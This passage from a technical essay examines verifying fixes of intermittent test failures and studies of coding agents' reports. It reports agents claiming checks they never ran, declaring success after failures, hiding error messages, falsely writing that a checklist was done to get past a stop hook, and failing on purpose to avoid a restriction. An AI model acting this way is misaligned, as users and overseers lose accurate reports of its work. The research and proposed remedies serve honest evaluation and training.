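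|---|---|---|
| Knative, 10 runs | 60% | 95% |
| Datadog, 20 runs | 36% | 90% |
| GitLab, 101 runs | 0.6% | 60% |

Datadog also offers an AI agent that repairs flaky tests with a failure rate of at least 5%. At a 5% failure rate, a useless repair would pass the default 20 runs more than a third of the time. Customers can raise the number of runs, and 59 would be better for these tests. GitLab's rule is the strongest of the three, mainly because it also requires finding the cause, although local runs can miss failures that occur only on a busy build server.

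The strength of the evidence from several days without a failure depends on how often the test runs. For the flaky tests that block the most work, GitLab's *Flaky tests* tells engineers to "lean hard on the agents" for a quick repair. GitLab's automation then closes the issue after three days without a failure. At 120 runs a day, three clean days would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.8%. With one run a night, the test in the running example would pass all three runs about 86% of the time even if the edit had fixed nothing.

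A test can also stop producing flaky results because nobody runs it. According to *times_flaked definition and timeframe*, CircleCI's build service stops marking a test as flaky after 14 days without a flaky result, even if the customer has stopped running the test. Datadog moves a test to "Fixed" after 30 days without flakiness, but excludes disabled tests because it has no data on them. Atlassian keeps running its quarantined tests in the background and restores them after a healthy period, according to *Taming test flakiness*.

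Mozilla's method comes closest to a proper before-and-after comparison. Mozilla's *Debugging Intermittent Test Failures* says that a fix for an intermittent failure is hard to verify and that the number of reruns should depend on how often the test failed. Mozilla also regularly posts failure counts to each bug report, such as 5 failures in 2,740 pushes (uploads of new code) in a week. If the next week had the same number of pushes and no failures, an edit that fixed nothing would have about a 3% chance of producing that result, provided nobody chose the first week because it had unusually many failures.

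Before merging, the agent can add logging that will help diagnose the failure if it returns. In the example, the test could record how long the server took to start. A failure after a fast start would point to a second cause, and a start that nearly reached the 60-second limit would be an early warning. The agent should add the logging before its 90 runs.

### Reopening the issue automatically

A team can close an issue early at little risk if a program automatically reopens it when the failure recurs. The Go programming language project uses a program that matches each new test failure against the error patterns in the project's issues and reopens a closed issue if it matches. Go Wiki's *Watchflakes* concludes that developers can close an issue as soon as the fix lands instead of waiting a few weeks.

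The program has also reopened issues by mistake. In Go's *x/build/cmd/watchflakes*, a developer noticed that the program had reopened several at once, apparently because people had closed them as duplicates before the actual fix. An agent can reduce this problem by naming the commit that contains the fix, so that only failures in builds that include that commit count. The model report does this in its first paragraph.

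syzbot, an automated system that looks for crashes in the Linux kernel, tracks the commit itself. The syzkaller documentation explains that syzbot considers a bug closed only when the fix has reached every kernel build it tests. A similar crash after that opens a new bug. The labels can still confuse people. Stern (2026), in *Problem unfixing a bug report*, wanted syzbot to test a new patch for a closed bug but couldn't change the report, and asked what the difference was between "fixed" and "closed".

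Google's developers had a related problem with a tool that files bugs when test failures cross a threshold and marks them as verified when the failures subside. In a change to LUCI, Google's build and test system, they stopped the tool from verifying bugs that people had filed by hand, because it could not determine what would count as resolving them. An agent can prevent this problem by stating in the issue what would justify reopening it.

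Some teams object to closing bugs automatically. In MongoDB's *Tune foliage so it doesn't auto-close tickets*, a team asks for flaky-test bugs to stay open until an engineer fixes them or decides they aren't real, because bugs that opened and closed automatically were hard to prioritize. That policy is also safer for an agent's repairs. If an issue is closed because the failures stopped, the record should give that reason instead of marking the bug as fixed.

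For bugs that affect customers, a staged release limits the damage while evidence accumulates. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* quotes Amazon as saying it waits at least an hour after releasing to a single server, at least 12 hours after the first group of regions, and two to four hours after each later group. Teams can also require a minimum amount of traffic, such as 100 requests. That is enough to expose a change that breaks the service, but 100 requests without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 3%. For a rare bug, the team should base the minimum on how often the bug occurred before the fix.

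### When users want a plain answer

A developer who asks whether a bug is fixed usually wants to know whether to stop working on it. Long qualifications can obscure the answer, and if an agent adds "this may still fail intermittently" to every report, the warning doesn't help developers decide.

Experience with test alarms suggests that users would soon ignore such warnings. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 84% of the changes from passing to failing in Google's tests involved a flaky test. Developers commonly ignored real failures in flaky tests because so many earlier ones had been false. Reports aren't alarms, but users will probably also ignore a warning that appears whether or not there is a problem.

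The objection is a good reason to make reports shorter, but not to leave out the uncertainty. The first paragraph of the model report has a verdict, one comparison and one condition for reopening, and most users can stop there. The details can go below it or in the issue, for whoever has to deal with the bug if it comes back. The same form works when the evidence is weaker:

- "Not confirmed. The test passed 20 runs, but it would do that about a third of the time without a fix. Keep the issue open for another 100 runs."
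- "Not reproduced. I saw no failures in 200 runs before the edit or 200 after it. Watch for the error on the build server, where it was first reported."

The agent should report the number most likely to change the user's decision. This is usually the count of failures before and after the edit, which is also harder to misread than "95% confidence". If the agent tried nine other edits first, the number of attempts may matter more. If a test failed on every run before the edit and passes now, the agent can usually just say "Fixed".

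Some users will still insist on a yes or no. The agent can then say whether to proceed as though the bug is fixed, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do as well as on the evidence. After the same 90 clean runs, it could tell the owner of a test whose failures are only a nuisance, "Yes, you can move on." But if the bug corrupts customer data and the agent hasn't demonstrated the cause, it should say, "No, don't turn the feature back on yet."

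## How accurately coding agents report their work

The model report for the running example would be useless if the agent had invented its 90 clean runs or left out a failure. Several studies have compared agents' reports with records of what the agents did and found that the reports often don't match the records.

Yang and colleagues sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and took at most one work report from each. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the agent's earlier messages and tool records, and another checked the results. Of the 435 reports they kept, 162 (the 37% mentioned at the start) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 100 of those contained more than one. A single miscount puts a report in this group, so the 37% isn't the share of reports whose main conclusion was wrong.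 In the part of the sample used to test a detector, 484 of 2,356 claims (21%) were false or unsupported, as calculated from the published percentages.

Some claims couldn't be checked because records were missing, so the true share may be higher. SWE-chat also covers only developers who chose to publish sessions from public repositories.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied a larger set of 20,574 sessions but counted only problems that developers complained about. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something or corrected the agent. The agent had misreported the status of its own work in 22.58% of these episodes, but this doesn't show how often agents' reports are wrong overall.

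The share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, although the overall number of problems per developer message fell. The growth isn't statistically significant among editor-based agents or command-line agents taken separately, so it may partly reflect a shift toward command-line agents, which had more complaints of this kind (27%, compared with 20% for editor-based agents).

Developers' complaints are a poor guide to whether an agent's claims about intermittent bugs are accurate. A developer whose test has just passed has no reason to complain, and if the failure returns a month later, any complaint will probably come in a different session.

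### Three ways a report can be wrong

An agent can claim a check it never ran, misreport the result of a check it did run, or draw too strong a conclusion from a real result. In the running example, the three faults might look like this:

| Fault | What happened | What the agent reports | What exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a check that never ran | The test ran once and passed | "The test passed all 59 runs" | The transcript shows only one run |
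| Misreporting a result | The test ran 59 times and failed once | "The test passed all 59 runs" | The transcript shows the failure |
| Drawing too strong a conclusion | The test ran once and passed | "The test passes, so the bug is fixed" | The old failure rate, and the chance of a pass without a fix |

Yang and colleagues classified the faults in 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Only 13 (3.8%) misstated what the agent had done or what an action had changed, and 21 (6.2%) misreported the outcome of a check. In one of the 21, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to the number of files checked (236), then reported "All clean." The number showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

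Of the 339 claims, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In some, the agent described unfinished work as complete, and in others it promised behavior that the code didn't deliver under certain conditions. In 56 claims (16.5%), the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that something worked.

One of those 56 concerned a plugin that hung at startup in OpenCode, a coding tool. The agent rebuilt the plugin and ran an initialization test, which passed in 19 milliseconds. It told the user that the plugin should now start normally. The user tried it immediately, and it still hung. The agent had reported the test result correctly, but the test used a mock client, a simple stand-in for OpenCode's real services, so it couldn't show whether the plugin would start in OpenCode.

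A premature claim about an intermittent bug is usually the same kind of mistake. An agent has little reason to invent a pass when the test passes 95% of the time. It can run the test, get a real pass, report it accurately and still be wrong to say the bug is fixed. The mistake is also harder to notice than the one with the plugin, because the user's own retry will usually pass too.

These percentages may understate the problem for intermittent bugs, because they include only mistakes that a user noticed and the agent admitted.

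### Claims of work that agents never did

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses OverclaimBench to test whether agents claim to have done work they didn't do. In its five scenarios, models review collections of files for tasks such as auditing a billing service for security problems or checking mathematical proofs. Twelve models attempted every scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three that involved code. The files in every scenario fit within each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so reading them all was feasible.

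The researchers judged each run in two steps:

1. A program searched the transcript for lines that appear in only one file. If at least one such line had reached the agent through a tool, the file counted as read.
2. If any files were unread, a language model compared the agent's final report with the list of them. It decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed a complete review.

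| Outcome | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read something from every file | 366 | – |
| It missed files and admitted it | 152 | 19.6% |
| It missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 27.5% |
| It missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Smyth and colleagues call the last two outcomes misleading, which together make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

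The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed 77%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

These rates may not apply to everyday work. The benchmark has only five scenarios, and the researchers made them demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. But the rule for counting a file as read was lenient. In 17.8% of the runs that counted as complete, the agent had read less than half of the lines.

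Comparing an agent's report with its transcript would catch an agent that claimed 59 runs after running the test once. But it would miss an agent that ran the test once, reported one pass and declared the bug fixed, because its account of its actions would match the transcript.

### Declaring success after a failure

Other studies compare the agent's claim with the final state of the system it worked on. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied "false success", in which an agent says it has completed a task but the system's records show otherwise. For example, an airline agent might say it has issued a refund when the database contains none.

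Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations involving eight models. Agents failed in 1,730 of them. They claimed success in 36% of these failures and admitted failure in 44%, and the other 20% were unclear. Nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks ended in a claim of success, compared with 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the result. This suggests that independent checking discourages false claims, but Advani treats it as a hypothesis because only the telecom tasks included such checking.

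Coding agents that worked with simulated personal apps did worse. When they failed a task and recorded a final status, they recorded "success" 76% of the time. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o, and the figure leaves out two agent designs that always record success when they finish.

In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 519 tasks on copies of popular kinds of websites. Each agent tried every task once on the normal site and once on an altered version, with changes such as decoy records or temporary errors. A program then checked the site's stored data. Of the six agents that read pages as text, four declared 99–100% of their altered runs finished, but 54–85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of their altered runs finished, but 55%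 and 58% of those had also failed.

The researchers designed the alterations to cause mistakes, so agents should fail less often in ordinary use. An agent that declares a run finished also isn't always claiming that it succeeded. But people could overcome the alterations, which lowered their success rate on a first attempt by 10 percentage points, compared with 18 to 28 points for the text-based agents.

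In the alteration most relevant to bug fixes, the site returned a success message without saving anything. Agents failed 70% of these runs. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received the false confirmation and stopped without checking the order's status. A single check would have exposed this problem, but it would rarely expose an intermittent bug.

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) suggests why agents may not notice such failures. In its small case study of business software, the agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had followed the user's rules. Faulty code produced error messages, but bad business decisions usually didn't. An intermittent bug that remains after an edit likewise produces no error on most runs.

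### Why automatic checks can miss a premature claim

If users can't rely on an agent's report, they might ask another language model to check it. Advani tested this with five models and several sets of instructions, using AUROC, the chance that a checker rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect checker scores 1. On the customer-service conversations, no combination of model and instructions scored above 0.65, even when the checker had the full task specification.

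The checkers tended to rate a conversation as complete if it ended with a confident claim of success, whatever had happened. A simple program that learned from word frequencies scored about 0.83. If a reviewer could read only the 10% of conversations that each method ranked most suspicious, the program's picks would include 72% of the false successes and the best language model's 13%. But half of the program's alarms would be false, and it only detects wording that tends to go with failure, not whether the work succeeded.

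FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, checks each claim in a report against the transcript of the agent's work and gives a reason for each verdict. Its instructions draw on the kinds of mistake they had found in the 339 disputed claims. The researchers compared it with the same model given the transcript and asked only to find unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
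|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claims found | 87% | 60% |
| Alarms that were correct | 91% | 79% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

Macro-F1 combines missed claims and false alarms into one score, averaged over faithful and unfaithful claims. Based on the percentages, FaithDetector missed 63 of the 484 unfaithful claims and raised 42 false alarms, while the simple request missed 195 and raised 78.

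These results look much better than Advani's, but the two aren't directly comparable. GPT-6 Astra is newer than any of the models Advani used as checkers, and FaithDetector checked whether the records supported a claim, not whether the task had succeeded. Yang and colleagues also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector.

Even a good detector could miss a premature claim about an intermittent bug, because the transcript would contain the edit and the passing test that the report described. To reject the claim, the detector would have to find the earlier failure rate and take it into account. If the user had only written "this test is flaky", the transcript might not contain a failure rate.

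The annotators who label the claims could make the same mistake. In one report, an agent said, without checking, that running *npm install* had created a particular file. FaithDetector flagged the claim, but the researchers accepted it because the command normally creates that file. Annotators might also accept a passing test as evidence that a nondeterministic bug is fixed, because it is normal evidence of a fix for most bugs.

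Checking the final state doesn't solve the problem if the check runs only once, because a single hidden run would usually pass as well.

### The nearest evidence on intermittent bugs

No published study appears to measure claims about intermittent bugs directly. The closest is a small experiment in *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that repair failing computer systems. In a modified version of one task, an outside process restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent had to state whether it had resolved the fault.

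In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent falsely reported that it had repaired the fault. Each time, it had tested the database with a write that happened to succeed just before the fault returned. On the normal version of the task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 attempts. The false reports therefore followed real checks that had passed, as a premature claim about an intermittent bug usually would.

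The experiment is too small to give a reliable rate. The exact 95% confidence interval for 11 in 17 is 38% to 86%. All the attempts also used the same agent setup and the same fault. The researchers designed the experiment to test their scoring program, which correctly marked all 11 as failures, and say it isn't evidence about the agents. It still shows that an agent can make this mistake, but not how often agents make it in ordinary work.

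Claims about speed raise a similar problem, because a program's running time varies between runs. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reran 30 performance fixes that coding agents had written and projects had accepted. Eighteen met the researchers' requirements, three fell short of the claimed gain, and nine gave no significant gain or made the program slower. The sample is small, but it suggests that a project accepting a fix is weak evidence for a claim that needs repeated measurement.

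In the two accounts of repairing flaky tests with Claude, much of the caution came from the developers. Meissner had to tell Claude to run larger batches, and Warne had to question its explanations.

Existing benchmarks include intermittent bugs, but they score the agent's repair and not the accuracy of its report. *DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 bugs from distributed systems, in which several machines or processes work together. About 18% are concurrency problems such as races and deadlocks. It scores each repair with a hidden test, which the researchers refined until it reliably failed on the faulty code. They dropped any bug for which they couldn't do this, which makes the score dependable.

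*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) runs each attack on a patched program ten times because some security bugs appear only on some runs. Ten runs would still usually miss a bug that appears in 5% of runs.

### An experiment with planted bugs

To measure these claims directly, researchers could plant bugs with known failure rates, ask agents to fix them and compare the agents' stated confidence with the results of many hidden reruns. The experiment could work like this:

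1. **Plant the bugs.** The researchers put a race or a wait that is too short into a working program. By adjusting the timing, they make versions that fail on 100%, 30%, 5% and 1% of runs, and confirm each rate with thousands of runs. The failures should come from real timing, since an agent would quickly spot a line that fails at random on purpose.
2. **Ask for a repair.** Each agent gets the code, a record of earlier failures and enough time to run the test as often as it chooses. It then repairs the bug and writes a report.
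3. **Record its confidence.** The agent states the probability that the bug is completely gone. Asking for a number may make it more careful, so half of the sessions should ask only for an ordinary report, and readers who don't know the result should judge how certain it sounds.
4. **Run the repaired program again.** The researchers run it about 6,000 times where the agent can't see the results. If every run passes, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.05%. Because they know the planted cause, they can also force the bad timing and check whether that cause is gone.
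5. **Compare confidence with results.** If an agent gives a 95% probability in 100 reports, about five of those repairs should turn out to have failed. If 20 have failed, the agent is clearly overconfident.

Similar comparisons for other tasks have found overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work gave the most accurate estimates. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also found that agents overestimated their own scores on average, though by less when they had more information.

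Using several failure rates would show whether an agent accounts for how rarely the bug occurs. The next table gives the share of "fixed" reports that would be wrong under two simple policies, assuming that 60% of edits remove the bug and the rest do nothing.

| Failure rate before the edit | Wrong if the agent claims a fix after 1 clean run | Wrong if it requires 59 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
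| 30% | 32% | almost 0% |
| 5% | 39% | 3% |
| 1% | 40% | 27% |

An agent that claims a fix after one passing run would look perfectly reliable on ordinary bugs but be wrong about 40% of the time on rare ones. An agent that always ran the test 59 times would do well on bugs with a 5% failure rate but poorly on those with a 1% rate. If an agent matched the number of runs to the failure rate, or lowered its confidence when it couldn't run enough, its stated probabilities would stay accurate in every row.

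Rare bugs may also be harder to repair, which would make an agent's claims to have fixed them wrong more often even if it reasoned well about the test runs. A second version of the experiment could separate the effect of repair difficulty from that of poor reasoning about the runs. The researchers would make the edit themselves, choosing a correct repair or a useless change by coin flip, and give the agent only the compiled program so that it couldn't read the edit. They would tell the agent the old failure rate and the 50% chance of a real repair.

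This version has a correct answer that the researchers can calculate. With an old failure rate of 5%, the probability of a real repair after n clean runs is:

1 / (1 + 0.95^n)

The justified confidence in the repair is then 51% after one clean run, 74% after 20 and 95% after 59. An agent that reports 95% confidence after one clean run has misjudged the evidence, even if the researchers chose the correct repair.

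The first version needs far more computing, but the cost is manageable. Testing 400 repaired programs 6,000 times each would cost about $14,400 at the earlier price of $0.006 per 30-second run.

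## Training agents to report the uncertainty that remains

Researchers could also use the planted-bug experiment for training, because it scores how well an agent's confidence matches the results. Agents learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts many tasks, a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behavior more common. For coding tasks, the reward is often one point if the tests pass after the agent finishes.

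Giving the agent one point when the test passes works well for a bug that makes the test fail every time. But if the bug makes it fail on 5% of runs and the grader runs it once, a useless edit earns the point 95% of the time. A complete fix always earns it, so finding the cause is worth only 0.05 points more, on average, than editing a comment. The agent's report doesn't affect the reward, so the agent gets the same reward whether it writes "fixed" after one clean run or runs the test another 58 times first.

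Running the final test more times solves only part of the problem. If the grader required 59 clean runs, fewer than 5% of useless edits would earn the point, but an agent would still get the same reward whether it wrote "fixed" or "not confirmed".

### Rewards for guessing and for looking successful

The same problem affects tests of knowledge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that if a correct answer scores one point and everything else scores zero, "I don't know" is never the best response, because any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this scoring, including SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's code changes pass a project's tests.

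Kalai and colleagues also argue that this kind of grading is why models keep giving confident guesses. They base this claim on their survey of benchmarks, not on a training experiment, so it is less certain than the proof.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the model is more than t confident. With a 90% target, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Suppose an agent's edit has a 60% chance of being a complete fix and otherwise leaves the bug's 5% failure rate unchanged. After one clean run, the chance that the bug is fixed is 61%, and claiming a fix has an expected score of about −2.9. The expected score becomes positive after 35 clean runs.

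Training on human preferences can also teach an agent to hide errors when evaluators see only part of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem with an example in which an agent installs software and the evaluator reads a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the evaluator doesn't suspect this, a failed installation with a clean log looks better than one with a visible error, so training rewards the agent for hiding the error.

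Lang and colleagues prove that when training on evaluators' feedback favors behavior that isn't the best, the agent must do at least one of two things. It makes evaluators overestimate its work more than the best behavior would (deceptive inflation), or it performs worse to keep them from underestimating its work (overjustification), for example by filling the log with unwanted detail. The proof assumes unlimited feedback, evaluators who choose according to a simple model of preference, and events that always look the same to the evaluator when they recur. The researchers tested the idea only in small simulations with a synthetic evaluator.

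A reviewer who sees one passing run usually can't tell a complete fix from a useless edit. The agent may not know which it has made either, but it does know how many times it ran the test and how many edits it tried, and it can leave those numbers out of its report.

Language models used as graders can also reward claims of success. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a system that learned to predict the output of software tools. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge model but didn't make the predictions more accurate. This doesn't happen with every judge. In another test they cite, persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

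Evidence from everyday use is weaker but more directly relevant. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Greenblatt describes agents that oversold incomplete work and almost never expressed doubt about its quality. In one case, an agent ran a setup script that produced errors, then reported that the task was done. Agents also seemed reluctant to run tests that might expose a flaw. Yet when Greenblatt asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't.

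He calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that the main cause is poor rewards on tasks that are hard to grade. His account rests mostly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually difficult tasks, and newer models have since replaced both. Smyth and colleagues cite his account alongside a 2026 experiment by Højmark and colleagues, which suggests that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they think graders reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty. None of this work tested intermittent bugs, so the link between rewards and premature claims is plausible but unproven.

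### A training task with hidden reruns

A better reward would depend on whether the failure comes back. The training task could work like this:

1. **Plant a bug.** As in the experiment, the developers put a bug with a known failure rate into a working program. They vary the rate between tasks, for example from 0.1% to 30%.
2. **Let the agent work.** The agent gets a record of earlier runs, edits the code and runs the test as often as it likes within a generous limit.
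3. **Ask for a probability.** The agent states how likely the failure is to appear at least once in 500 further runs.
4. **Run the program.** The grader does the 500 runs where the agent can't see them, using its own copy of the test in case the agent weakened the original.
5. **Calculate the reward.** The agent earns one point if no run fails, minus a penalty that depends on how far its stated probability was from the result.

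The agent should be asked to predict failures in 500 hidden runs, rather than whether the bug is completely gone, because the grader can check that prediction. The runs should cover several machines and levels of load, or the agent will learn to predict failures in only one sandbox.

Training an agent to state accurate probabilities may not change its ordinary reports. When asked how likely it is that the bug is fixed, the agent could answer "38%" and still write "fixed" to the user. The grader could instead give the report to a reader, either a person or another model, and score the probability that the reader infers from it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar earlier method, in which a listener's impression of the speaker's confidence determines the speaker's reward.

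### Scoring the stated probability

The penalty should come from a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring stated probabilities under which the best expected score comes from stating one's true belief. The simplest is the Brier score:

loss = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the failure appears in the hidden runs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the true chance is 10%. An agent that says 10% loses 0.9² = 0.81 if the failure appears and 0.1² = 0.01 if it doesn't, so its expected loss is:

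0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09

An agent that says 0% loses 1 point if the failure appears and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is 0.10. The honest answer therefore scores only 0.01 points better per task on average, and in nine tasks out of ten the overconfident answer scores slightly better. Even if the grader scored both answers on the same tasks, the honest answer's average advantage would take about 140 tasks to reach twice its standard error. In training, the much larger variation in the repair reward could easily hide such a small difference.

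The difference is much larger for very premature claims. If the true chance is p, reporting 0% adds p² to the expected loss. The next table uses the earlier priors for the running example: 60% for a complete fix, 20% for a partial fix that leaves a 0.5% failure rate, and 20% for no effect.

| Clean runs so far | Justified chance of a failure in 500 more runs | Extra loss from saying 0% |
|---|---|---|
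| 1 | 38% | 0.14 |
| 59 | 19% | 0.04 |
| 299 | 6% | 0.004 |
| 598 | 1.5% | 0.0002 |

The Brier score strongly discourages a confident claim after one clean run, but it assigns almost the same penalty to an agent that says 1.5% as to one that says 0%. It also gives the agent a reason to test, because with these priors, running the test up to 59 times before answering lowers the expected loss from 0.24 to 0.12.

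The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty more heavily. Its loss is −ln of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome. The next table compares the two scores when the true chance is 10%.

| Stated chance of failure | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| 0.1% | 0.100 | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.100 | infinite |

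Under the logarithmic score, saying 0.1% is as bad as saying 50%. But the score can discourage repairs because its losses have no upper limit. Damani and colleagues point out that if a correct answer earns one point and the logarithmic loss is subtracted, a model may do best by giving a wrong answer on purpose. In the hidden-rerun task, an agent could leave the bug alone, predict a failure with certainty and score almost exactly zero. Attempting a repair and honestly reporting its confidence would give the agent a higher expected score only if the repair's chance of passing all 500 runs is above about 65%.

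The Brier score avoids this problem. If an agent honestly reports the chance s that its edit will pass the hidden runs, its expected reward is s − s(1 − s) = s², so a better repair always has a higher expected reward. The logarithmic score also works if the developers allow only answers between 1% and 99% and award more than 4.6 points for a successful repair.

At the earlier price of $0.006 per 30-second run, 500 hidden runs cost $3, so 100,000 training attempts would cost $300,000. Stopping at the first failure avoids most of these runs when the bug appears often and the edit has not affected it. Planting bugs in small programs would save more. If each run takes a tenth of a second, 500 runs take less than a minute.

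### Experiments on training stated confidence

Damani and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with the same kind of reward, one point for a correct answer minus the Brier loss. For each question, the model reasoned, answered, analyzed its uncertainty and stated its confidence. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs in two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed, as an agent does after too few test runs.

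Calibration error compares average confidence with accuracy within groups of answers that have similar stated confidence. An error of 0.37 means the two differed by 37 percentage points on average. The last column is an average over six sets of questions that weren't used in training.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
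| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a request to analyze uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Reward for correctness, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer. Adding the Brier loss nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and hardly changed accuracy. In a similar experiment on 15,000 mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

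Changing the reward helped much more than asking the model to analyze its uncertainty. When the researchers told the calibration-trained model to skip that analysis, its error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Telling coding agents to "be honest about your uncertainty" will therefore probably help less than making their reward depend on it.

These results come from question answering and mathematics, where the model can't gather more evidence before it answers. A coding agent can, so it also has to learn when to keep testing.

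### Rewarding an honest confession

OpenAI has instead tried rewarding a model for admitting what went wrong. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. After finishing a task, the model writes a second output, called a confession, that lists what a good answer should have done, states whether its answer did it, and describes any uncertainties. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps its original reward even if it admits to cheating.

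Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be an easier way than lying to earn the reward for a confession, even when the model can fool the judge on the task, since a model that knows how it cheated can point to the evidence. They tested this with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to put a false word count after each one. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting these failures in the answers, but the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%.

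When a model misbehaved on several evaluations that the training hadn't covered, the trained version was more likely than the original to confess which requirement it had broken. Confessions seemed to get worse on one of these evaluations, which tested whether a model would fail on purpose to avoid a restriction. Most of those cases were borderline, because the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explain why.

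For the agent that ran the test once, a good confession might read:

> I haven't established that I fixed the intermittent failure. I ran the test once after the edit, and it passed, but it used to pass 95% of the time, so it would probably have passed anyway.

Barak and colleagues found that models were less likely to confess failures caused by confusion than intentional ones. An agent that believes one pass proves a fix doesn't think it has anything to confess. They also warn that a model may answer honestly only the questions that someone thought to ask. When requesting a confession, trainers should therefore ask how often the test failed before the edit, how many times it ran afterward, and how likely those results would be if the edit had done nothing.

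Unlike hidden reruns, confessions don't require the judge to know the right answer, so developers can add them to any training task.

### Transcript checks, instructions and completion gates

Developers could also reward reports that match the transcript, using a check like FaithDetector or the one in OverclaimBench. Users who want a remedy that needs no training could instruct the agent to report run counts, or use a completion gate, a tool that blocks a claim until the agent has done enough runs. The table compares the methods on two of the faults described earlier.

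| Method | The agent invents 59 clean runs | The agent reports one real pass and writes "fixed" |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from hidden reruns | Lower reward if the failure returns | Lower reward if the failure returns |
| Reward from a transcript check | Lower reward | Usually no effect, unless the check considers the old failure rate |
| Instruction to report run counts | No protection | The user can see that there was only one run |
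| Gate that counts runs itself | Blocks the claim | Blocks the claim |

A transcript check takes little compute and gives the agent immediate feedback about invented results. Hidden reruns, by contrast, penalize an invented count only when the repair fails. The two rewards would work well together.

Instructions are the easiest method to try, but agents don't always follow them. The prompts in OverclaimBench included an instruction to report how the review was scoped, but Smyth and colleagues still judged most reports on incomplete reviews to be misleading. A request for specific numbers, such as "give the failures and total runs before and after your edit", should work better than a general request, because a user can see if a number is missing and check the ones the agent gives.

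Greenblatt tried several ways of stopping agents from finishing too early. Telling them to be thorough often had no effect. A checklist to complete before finishing helped somewhat, and a second agent that reviewed the work helped further. He also used a stop hook, a script that runs when the agent tries to finish, to keep the agent working until it wrote that it had completed the checklist. Agents sometimes wrote this when it was false. With Claude Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made the overall results worse because the agent spent too long on unproductive steps.

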